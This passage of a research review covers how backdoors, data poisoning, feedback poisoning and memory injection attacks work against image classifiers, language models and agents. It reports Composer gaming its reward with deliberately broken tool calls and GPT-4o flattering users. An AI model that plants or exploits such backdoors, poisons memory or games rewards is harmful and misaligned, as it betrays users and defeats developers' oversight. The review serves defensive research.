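The same method improved an existing backdoor called TrojanNN, which designs its trigger before it retrains the model. Optimizing the trigger and the model together raised the attack success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points at the same trigger size and transparency. Nguyen and colleagues designed their trigger so that it would not fool a clean model, but an attacker using this method benefits when the trigger itself helps cause the misclassification, as in an evasion attack. A detector that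 combined Neural Cleanse with a test of individual inputs did only slightly better against the improved backdoor than the input test alone.

### When resistance to evasion increases exposure to backdoors

Adversarial training against evasion might seem likely to stop backdoors as well, since a trigger is also a change to the input. In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, reported the opposite. They put a small patch on 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class and all correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, that is half of the class. The results, in percent, were:

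| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on evasive images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

A training method that gives provable guarantees against evasion had the same side effect, raising backdoor success on MNIST from 36% to 92%. Weng and colleagues also found the trade-off in wider networks, with stronger and weaker evasive images, and under two measures of how much those images were changed.

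They suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint features, which a small change can erase, and more on prominent ones. A patch that always appears with the same label is a prominent and reliable feature. In its meta-review of the paper, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) considered it better to state the finding as a tendency of robust models to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

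Some results do not fit a simple trade-off. Adding denoising layers to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave it no resistance to evasion, but backdoor success still rose to 99.6%. On MNIST, combining those layers with adversarial training gave 91% accuracy on evasive images and only 21% backdoor success, close to the 17% for ordinary training.

The effect on backdoor defences also varied. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering did badly. On CIFAR-10, when half of the target class was poisoned, 48% to 50% of the images they removed were poisoned, about the same as if they had removed images at random. But Neural Cleanse, which can also repair a model after finding its trigger, became more effective. It reduced the success of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 to 1% in the adversarially trained model and 39% in the ordinary one. In both comparisons, the ordinary model had learned from mislabelled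 poison and the adversarially trained model from correctly labelled poison, so the type of training may not be the only cause.

### Which findings have held up

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an early counterexample, a backdoor that succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the outcome depends on the kind of evasive image used in training and on how much it may be changed. When they added a patch to 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images and kept the correct labels, backdoor success rose with the limit on changes to each pixel, reaching 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Weng and colleagues had found 100% backdoor success at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, but with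 ten times as much poison.

Training on images with moved pixels worked much better against patches than training on images with changed pixel values. It reduced backdoor success from 100% to 3%, with clean accuracy of 84%. Random distortion that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left backdoor success at 45%. Moving pixels did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but training with small changes to pixel values reduced that attack's success from 98% to 5%. Combining both kinds of training reduced average success across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points.

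Newer results also point both ways. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that adversarial training greatly improved resistance to evasion in three CIFAR-10 networks but did not reduce the success of its backdoor, Grond, whose trigger is itself a kind of evasive pattern. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, weakened backdoors with a method closely related to adversarial training. It minimizes

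average of L + (κ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓL‖²

where L is the model's error on an image and ∇ₓL measures how sharply that error changes with the pixels. A larger κ makes the model less sensitive to small changes, including triggers. In a mathematical model of wide networks, Granziol proves that it also reduces how closely the model can fit its training data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, raising κ reduced backdoor success but always reduced clean accuracy too. Training for longer recovered some accuracy but strengthened the backdoor again.

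Granziol's poison had false labels and Weng and colleagues' had correct ones, which may explain much of the disagreement. A false label conflicts with the rest of the image, so a model that changes its answers less readily has more trouble learning it. When the label is correct, the trigger is just one more feature that predicts the right class. But labels cannot explain everything, because Gao and colleagues stopped a patch trigger with correct labels by changing the kind of adversarial training.

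The evidence therefore does not support the broad claim that making a network more resistant to evasion makes it less resistant to backdoors. It does support the narrower claim that common forms of adversarial training can make a network more readily learn a small patch placed in correctly labelled examples. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) likewise summarizes the experimental literature as showing a trade-off only for certain types of attack. These later studies test defences, so they neither confirm nor contradict the reinforcement between attacks that Pang and colleagues measured.

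The defender of a continual learner may repeat adversarial training, as Dai and colleagues' defender did whenever a new kind of evasion appeared. If a batch contained correctly labelled examples containing a trigger, the update might strengthen a backdoor while improving resistance to evasion. Defenders would have to test each update for both effects.

### Overfitting and memorization as possible causes

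Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, review how defences affect risks they were not designed for. They conjecture that two properties of training underlie these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorization concerns a single training example i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, if i was in the training data) − P(correct on i, if it was not)

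A rare malware file that the model classifies correctly only because it trained on that exact file would have a value near 1. A common file would have a value near 0, since the model could learn to classify it from similar files.

The review identifies factors that affect how well adversarial training works and how easily a model is poisoned, such as the size of the dataset, the number of rare classes and the model's capacity (roughly, its number of parameters). To predict a defence's side effect on another risk, researchers look for factors that influence both. Adversarial training needs high capacity, which also helps a model learn poison, so capacity suggests that robustness and the risk of poisoning rise together. But rare classes make adversarial training less effective and poisoning easier, which suggests the opposite. Duddu and colleagues leave experts to judge which factor dominates.

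Model capacity does not seem to explain much of the trade-off in Weng and colleagues' results. Doubling the filters in each layer of the adversarially trained ImageNet model raised backdoor success only from 65% to 69%, a far smaller change than the difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

Memorization, as defined here, also describes only some backdoors. If 500 images carry the same trigger, removing one hardly affects what the model learns, so each image has a memorization value near 0 even though together they plant a backdoor. This may be why *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) found that privacy training, which limits the influence of any one record, suppressed a language-model backdoor only when few records were poisoned.

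Outlier removal can help against both attacks, since poisoned files and evasive inputs often look unusual. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) uses this reasoning to classify defences against evasion and poisoning as aligned. Under the paper's definition, two defences conflict if the later one undoes the earlier one's changes or blocks something the earlier one relies on. The "aligned" label is too broad for a trigger that does not look unusual, such as the correctly labelled patches that Spectral Signatures failed to find.

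### Training one defence against both attacks

*Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for electricity networks against both attacks together. In these networks, a central controller tells rooftop solar panels and batteries how much power to supply, and an attacker who falsifies its commands can disturb the voltage or damage equipment. The defence places a detector at each inverter, the device that connects a panel or battery to the network. The detector predicts the command from local conditions x as α·x, and raises an alarm if the actual command p differs from this by more than a threshold τ. An attacker can evade the detector by keeping a false command within the threshold, and can distort the prediction by poisoning historical data.

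The defence solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem fits the predictor to 1,000 historical records, some of them poisoned:

min over α and δ of ½ Σᵢ (α·xᵢ − pᵢ + δᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |δᵢ|

Each δᵢ is a correction that can absorb a suspicious value of pᵢ, and λ sets the penalty for using corrections. This is equivalent to squaring small errors but counting large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits how far any single false command can pull the predictor. The outer problem chooses λ and τ to best separate normal from malicious commands in 200 labelled examples. How strongly the predictor resists poison therefore depends on what works best for detecting evasion.

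ul Abdeen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a standard small distribution network. The baseline fitted the predictor by ordinary least squares and tuned its threshold on the same labelled examples. With 30% of the historical data poisoned, detection accuracy in percent was:

| Size of poisoned changes | 40% evasion: joint | 40% evasion: baseline | 70% evasion: joint | 70% evasion: baseline | 100% evasion: joint | 100% evasion: baseline |
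|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82.8 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| 70% | 82.6 | 75.3 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 71.1 | 93.4 | 76.9 | 92.9 | 83.5 |

The percentages in the headings give the size of the change to each command. Stronger poison made evasion much harder for the baseline to detect, but had little effect on the joint defence. With only 10% of the data poisoned, the joint defence was at most 2.6 points better than the baseline, which is within the usual variation between runs.

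The baseline results are also some evidence that the attacks can reinforce each other without joint planning, since the simulation did not tailor the false commands to the poison. But every test included poison, so the results do not show how much harm evasion would have done alone. They also do not show how much of the benefit comes from solving the two problems together, because the least-squares baseline has no protection against poison. A predictor that resisted poison with a fixed λ would have been a better comparison. An attacker who knew the method could also have kept the poison just below the level that triggers the corrections.

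A different approach is to prove that no attack within certain limits can change a prediction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends such guarantees to attackers who corrupt both training data and test inputs. The method trains on random samples of the data and adds random noise to features, labels and test inputs, so that limited corruption can have only a limited effect on the result. The limits can cover the number of poisoned examples, the size of the changes to them, and the changes to the test input.

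The energy defence relies instead on the 200 labelled examples being genuine. Ul Abdeen and colleagues assume that experts have checked them carefully, which is reasonable for a detector trained once. But a detector retrained every month would need newly checked examples whenever normal conditions changed, and an attacker who corrupted those examples could influence both the threshold and how much poison the predictor tolerated.

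## Language models and agents that keep learning

Researchers tested the joint attacks above on models trained only once, but companies keep changing the language models they have released. A language model generates text, and an agent is a system that lets a language model use tools such as a database or a web browser. Developers may train the model on new data or on users' reactions, or the system may save notes that it reads later. Attackers can try to exploit any of these changes.

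### Three ways a deployed system changes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes repeated fine-tuning, the first kind of change. It reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. Post-training turns a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning to make highly rated responses more likely.

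OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, so an update may repeat post-training on a base model instead of continuing from the last release. In that case, a backdoor from pretraining would go through only one round of post-training before each release, and the rounds would not accumulate. Poison in the post-training data would return whenever OpenAI reused that data.

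The second kind of change is training on user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the code editor Cursor does this with its Composer model. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. With an earlier model, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

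Agents can also keep learning by storing memories. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, saves facts such as a user's preferred formats and uses them in later conversations (Microsoft, 2026). The model's parameters stay the same, so this is continual learning only in a broad sense. After an attack, deleting a poisoned note removes its direct effect, while removing a backdoor from the parameters takes more training and may fail.

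### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the extra text usually used to train larger models dilutes the poison.

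The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents evenly into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The literature calls this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor rather than availability poisoning because the gibberish appears only after the trigger.

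The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

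The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

A growing archive of clean data may therefore offer little protection if poison is mixed in throughout training. In another test, however, clean training after the poison stopped slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast the backdoor weakened depended on how the poison had been spread over the training batches, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at first. A high success rate at release therefore does not show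 how long a backdoor will last.

Anthropic claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

### Whether backdoors survive further fine-tuning

Later experiments suggest that simple backdoors often fade but that attackers can design more durable ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who poisons a model before publishing it for others to adapt. The model should classify the sentiment of a film review, but the backdoor makes it refuse to answer when a few extra tokens follow the review.

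The researchers then fine-tuned the model twice without any poison. The first round used clean film reviews. The second used mathematics and programming problems, along with some of the clean reviews. Attack success, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Fixed rare tokens | 100 | 70 | Under 30 |
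| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fixed rare tokens | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Fixed rare tokens | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P-Trojan, their own attack, chooses trigger tokens so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task push the model in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.20 for the fixed trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan. This approach is similar to that of *BadGCL*, the durable backdoor for graph learners. Triggers optimized only to work well at release succeeded every time at first, but only 15% to 29% of the time after both rounds.

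Cui and colleagues explain the persistence with a bound on the backdoor's error after further training:

error after ≤ error before + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos φ

Here Δ limits how far the parameters move, G limits the size of the gradients, and cos φ is the similarity between the two directions. β and υ are positive constants. The last term lowers the bound when the directions agree, but the middle term grows with the square of Δ. The bound therefore rules out a rise in error only if Δ is at most 2υG cos φ/β. It also assumes that the model does not get worse at the original clean task.

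That assumption failed when the researchers left the film reviews out of the second round. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%, and attack success fell to 67%. Replaying clean reviews raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%. Freezing some parameters also kept the backdoor fully effective, but the model then solved only 10% of the programming problems. The near-perfect persistence in the table therefore depended partly on the user's efforts to prevent forgetting.

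Cui and colleagues do not report how often P-Trojan's tokens cause a refusal in a model that never trained on poisoned data. Some of the attack's success could therefore be ordinary evasion, as with the triggers optimized for image learners.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) includes that control, and its clean models never produced the attacker's output, with or without a trigger. It also addresses the question Souly and colleagues left open. Backdoors planted in pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. One design of poisoned text produced this result, while another planted a much weaker backdoor. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, hundreds of times its share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the result does not show that 250 documents would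 be enough.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors in agents that write software can also survive fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They find that a strong initial backdoor and gradients compatible with the clean training may help backdoors persist. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence after fine-tuning agents whose backdoors were not specially designed to last.

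### When harmless training strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a backdoor that hardly works after fine-tuning. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to teach them to call an attacker-controlled tool. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards, it succeeded 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% of the time on others.

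The attacker's tool gives correct answers during training, so the model earns more reward by calling it than by answering on its own. The tool's responses can also give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remain when it calls no tools. A developer who tested the model just after fine-tuning would find almost no sign of the problem. Lai and colleagues also used language models as auditors, but these did badly too, with a precision of 4.5%, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

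The attack requires the attacker's tool to be available while the developer trains the model, so blocking outside tools during reinforcement learning would presumably remove the extra reward. The training is harmless only in that the developer's data and reward are clean. The attacker still influences it through the tool's answers.

### Learning from users' reactions

Training on feedback can change a model in unwanted ways even when nobody attacks it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour. The company returned to an earlier version within days.

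Cursor had a similar problem with how it turned users' reactions into rewards. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues explain that Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

A malicious user could try to cause such changes deliberately. In Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues' *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker can only send prompts and rate the answers, so the prompt has to get the model to produce a false statement, which the attacker then upvotes. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to other users.

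The prompt works best when the model is about equally likely to give the true and false answers. As a simple illustration, suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p. An upvote is possible only in that case, and it raises the model's score for the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average effect of one query is then proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Rewards can't make the false answer more likely if the model never gives it or already always does. Hillel and colleagues' prompts produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B.

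They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them malicious. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the target question. For invented financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model produced the false news 73% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for a drop in overall ability would probably miss the attack.

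The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It produced insecure code 60% of the time, but usually returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with a backdoor planted through preference data. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the responses they generated.

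The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though they describe these results as comparable to their main ones. The feedback was simulated, so the results do not show what would get past a commercial provider's filters.

### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

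Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts in which 31 companies told assistants to remember a business as a trusted source or something similar. The companies hid most of these prompts behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page. How well these attempts worked varied by assistant and over time. The user had to click the button, and the instruction could enter only that user's memory. This was poisoning without probing, because the companies could not see the assistants' answers.

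An agent that shares one memory among all its users gives an attacker more opportunities. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. One target is an agent that answers questions about medical records. For each new question, the agent retrieves a few similar past questions with their reasoning and uses them as examples.

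An attacker asks an agent about one patient and adds a plausible reason to look up a different patient instead. The agent follows this reasoning and saves it with the question. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the added text until the saved question looks ordinary. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve the saved questions and reasoning, imitate them and return the wrong patient's data.

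| Agent and data | Model | Malicious records saved (%) | Later questions misdirected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient numbers | GPT-4 | 96 | 57 |
| Medical records, medications | GPT-4 | 99 | 90 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96 | 77 |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99 | 99 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100 | 69 |

The attack had little effect on unrelated questions in the medical and shopping tests, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions by 10 points. Dong and colleagues think accuracy fell because the agent retrieved too few legitimate examples.

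The same query can therefore both probe and poison the system. The answer shows the attacker whether the agent accepted the false connection, and the agent saves the exchange for later use. In the malware example, by contrast, a probe becomes training data only if the vendor later selects and labels the file. A poisoned memory can also affect the agent's answer to the next question without a training run.

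It is unclear how much the attacker gains from reading the agent's responses. MINJA shortens its queries in planned steps, and Dong and colleagues do not compare it with an attacker who cannot see the responses. The medical and exam agents also saved every exchange, so a successful attack on another user could add one more bad record to the memory, although the experiments did not measure this.

### Existing records and earlier attacks

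Legitimate records already in an agent's memory can make malicious ones less effective. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, these rates fell to 7% and 0%.

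The attack recovered to 38% and 27% when the researchers doubled the number of malicious queries to four and let the agent retrieve ten records instead of three. But the memory held ten records, six legitimate and four malicious, so the agent could have retrieved all of them. That would not happen in a system with thousands of records.

Dong and colleagues found that legitimate records gave less protection. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. Their attacker sent 15 malicious queries, and the harmless ones did not mention the targeted patient or product. The number of legitimate records about the targeted subject may therefore matter more than the memory's total size.

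In a rare direct test of two attacks on one language system, they also tried their attack on a memory already poisoned for a different target. The earlier attack reduced the second attack's success from 50% to 30% on patient numbers and from 87% to 70% on medications.

The cause is uncertain, though, because the memory with the earlier attack contained 15 more records, and extra records of any kind might have weakened the second attack. A fair comparison would add 15 harmless records to the other memory. Each result also comes from one target and 30 test questions. Dong and colleagues do not report whether the second attack weakened the first.

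### Defences for memory

Checking each query before the agent saves it requires some idea of what to look for. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. When they described the attack on medical agents, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries about patient numbers but none of the 135 in the shopping test. When they told it to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the patient-number queries and 53 of the shopping queries, but wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

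Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a defence in which a model gives each new memory record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 of them malicious. All 82 received the highest possible score, so a second check based on the same score would not have removed any of them.

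Newer defences do better in some tests. *MIND* (2026), which filters the records an agent retrieves, cut injection success on exam questions from 50% to 4%. On a second set of questions, it cut one measure of attack success from 73% to 34%, which still leaves a considerable risk. *SMSR* (2026) offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee, part of which formalizes how legitimate records dilute an attack.

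Defences against one route of attack may not cover others. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against malicious instructions in prompts only partly cover memory poisoning. An attacker can also place false information on a web page and wait for an agent to read and save it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that defence research has mostly considered attacks like MINJA and an earlier attack that writes to memory directly. *MemPoison* (2026) tests more broadly, with 1,227 cases covering three routes into memory. It runs each case with and without the poison to separate the attack's effect from the agent's ordinary mistakes.

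### How far the image results carry over

Cui and colleagues found three effects in language models that the image experiments had suggested. Simple backdoors faded, aligning a backdoor with clean learning helped it last, and methods against forgetting could preserve it. However, they tested the effect of replay on only one model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

Other findings from the image experiments transfer less well to language models. An image backdoor could fail because the learner had forgotten the attacker's target class. A language model is unlikely to forget how to write a refusal or call a tool, so further training may be less likely to disable a backdoor in this way. The strengthening that Lai and colleagues observed has no close equivalent in the image experiments, because in reinforcement learning the model's own actions affect what it learns next, while the image learners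 trained on images and labels that someone else supplied.

These language experiments include almost nothing comparable to attacks on plasticity. In one possible exception, Cui and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the mathematics problems after both rounds of training, compared with 59% for the model without a backdoor. The backdoor may have made new learning harder, but the poisoned model solved 57% to 58% when the researchers reversed the order of the rounds, so the training order may have mattered more.

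The evidence for links between threats in language systems varies a great deal:

| Possible link | Evidence in language systems |
|---|---|
| Replay or freezing preserves a backdoor | Observed in one 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| Reinforcement learning strengthens a weak backdoor | Observed in two models while the attacker's tool was available |
| Prompts and ratings act as poison | Observed with simulated feedback, mainly in one 7-billion-parameter model |
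| Queries act as poison through memory | Observed in test agents with a shared memory |
| An earlier memory attack weakens a later one | Observed for two targets, with an uncertain cause |
| Reading the answers helps an attacker improve the poison | Inferred; no comparison with an attacker who cannot read them |
| Availability poisoning helps or hinders a backdoor | Inferred from image learners |

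Frequent updates make it plausible that an attacker could use probing to improve the poison. A user of a system like Cursor's could send misleading feedback in the morning and test a new version the same day. However, feedback from many other users would also change the model between tests, so the attacker might not be able to tell whether the poison caused a different answer. With a shared memory, the attacker can see the effect of each query much sooner, so it would be easier to test there first whether probing leads to better poison.

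## Designing one evaluation for all three threats

None of the studies described so far runs availability poisoning, black-box probing and a backdoor against the same continual learner. Pang and colleagues combined a poisoned model with altered inputs, but their model did not learn new tasks afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues tracked a backdoor across up to 20 tasks, but their attacker sent no queries and did not try to lower accuracy. A joint test would have to combine separate components, and several researchers have called for some of them.

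### Calls for joint testing

In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 70 defences against poisoning and found no coherent benchmark for comparing them. Researchers had tested around fifty against backdoors triggered by a patch, but only eleven against triggers that form a meaningful part of the image. They had tested roughly one defence in six against more than one kind of trigger. Cinà and colleagues also concluded that researchers know little about how poisoning interacts with other attacks, and called for work on securing models against several threats at once.

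Three years later, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, still described the combined effect of poisoning and evasion as underexplored. They ask for shared datasets, reproducible protocols and common metrics. They suggest four metrics but do not say how to calculate them: poisoning success, stealth, loss of robustness and the amount of computing needed. They also list continual learning as an open research direction and suppose that regular updates make a model more resistant to traditional poisoning. Pawlak and colleagues had concluded that poisoning does more harm in continual learning than in joint training, so the two groups disagree on whether continual learning makes models more or less vulnerable to poisoning.

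Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, propose describing every attack on a continual learner by its budget, visibility and impact. They observe that researchers rarely report all three together. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time means little to a defender who does not know how much data the attacker controlled or whether anyone would have noticed. Their categories were written with poisoning and backdoors mainly in mind, so a test that includes probing needs a few additions:

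| Axis | What Sharshar and colleagues include | Possible additions for probing |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Share of data poisoned, number of tasks reached, size of changes | Number of queries |
| Visibility | Effect on current accuracy, rarity of the trigger | Unusual patterns of queries |
| Impact | Attack success on later tasks, forgetting, final accuracy | Success of evasive inputs, queries saved on the next attack |

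### What Amulet can test

Amulet, a software library from Waheed and colleagues, already provides many attacks and defences through one interface. It covers eight risks, including evasion, poisoning, theft of a model through its outputs, several privacy attacks and unfair treatment of groups. A researcher can train a model with a defence against one risk and then measure how well an attack of another kind works on it.

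One experiment tested whether privacy training stops a backdoor. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, adapted to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave them the target label. In the table, a smaller ε means a stricter limit on how much any one sentence can change the model. Attack success, in percent, was:

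| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Privacy training, ε = 8 | Privacy training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | Almost 100 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Testing only one number of poisoned sentences can mislead, because privacy training looks like an excellent defence against 67 but useless against 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern with a known bound, under which an attacker must change at least (1/ε) log τ records to make an attack τ times more effective against a learner with privacy level ε. With ε = 1 and τ = 100, that is only about five records, so the protection against 67 sentences went well beyond what the bound guarantees.

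ONION, a defence designed for this kind of backdoor, deletes words that look out of place. It held attack success at about 8% whether the attacker poisoned 6 sentences or 3,367, and lowered clean accuracy by roughly two points. It removed the trigger from every test sentence, so the remaining 8% is probably ordinary misclassification.

Other experiments measured how closely a surrogate trained on a target model's outputs could copy it. Removing up to 40% of the training data as outliers lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 71%, but the surrogate's agreement with it fell only from 87% to 84%. Adversarial training seemed to make copying easier. As the defender trained on larger changes to the inputs, agreement rose from 88% to almost 100% on photographs of faces. On CIFAR-10, agreement fell from 84% to 79%, then rose to 87%.

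Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may increase the risk of model theft, but this comparison gives no figure for copying an undefended model. In the outlier experiment, the surrogates agreed with undefended models 95% of the time on faces and 87% on CIFAR-10. Most of the adversarially trained models were harder to copy than that, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. The face model that was easiest to copy had also dropped to 66% accuracy, and a model that gives nearly the same answer to every input would be easy to copy.

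These experiments pair a defence with an attack, but do not run two attacks together. Both of the library's poisoning attacks are backdoors, so it has no availability poisoning. It also cannot yet combine two defences that each change how the model trains. The experiments train models on fixed datasets, and none of the listed metrics measures forgetting or how long an attack lasts. However, the poisoning attacks take a dataset as input, so a researcher could probably apply them to one task at a time and write the update loop separately.

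### Sixteen conditions

The following design is an original illustration, not a published protocol. It uses the malware classifier that a vendor updates every month for a year. The first three updates are clean. A different kind of attack can begin in each of months 4, 6 and 8. The last four updates are clean, so that researchers can see which effects of the attacks persist.

| Threats present | Combinations | Orders for each | Conditions |
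|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Three | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | | 16 |

Three learners and ten random seeds bring the total to 16 × 3 × 10 = 480 runs. The learners should differ in how they prevent forgetting. For example, one could use elastic weight consolidation, another could use a replay buffer, and the third could add new parts to its network. Each seed should give every condition the same starting parameters and the same clean files, so that differences between conditions come from the attacks.

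The attackers can use up to 200 poisoned files and 1,000 queries in total. Availability poisoning and the backdoor each get 100 files, so that each is equally strong alone and in combination, and clean files fill any unused places. The combination still contains twice as much poison as either attack alone, so two extra conditions should test each attack alone with all 200 files.

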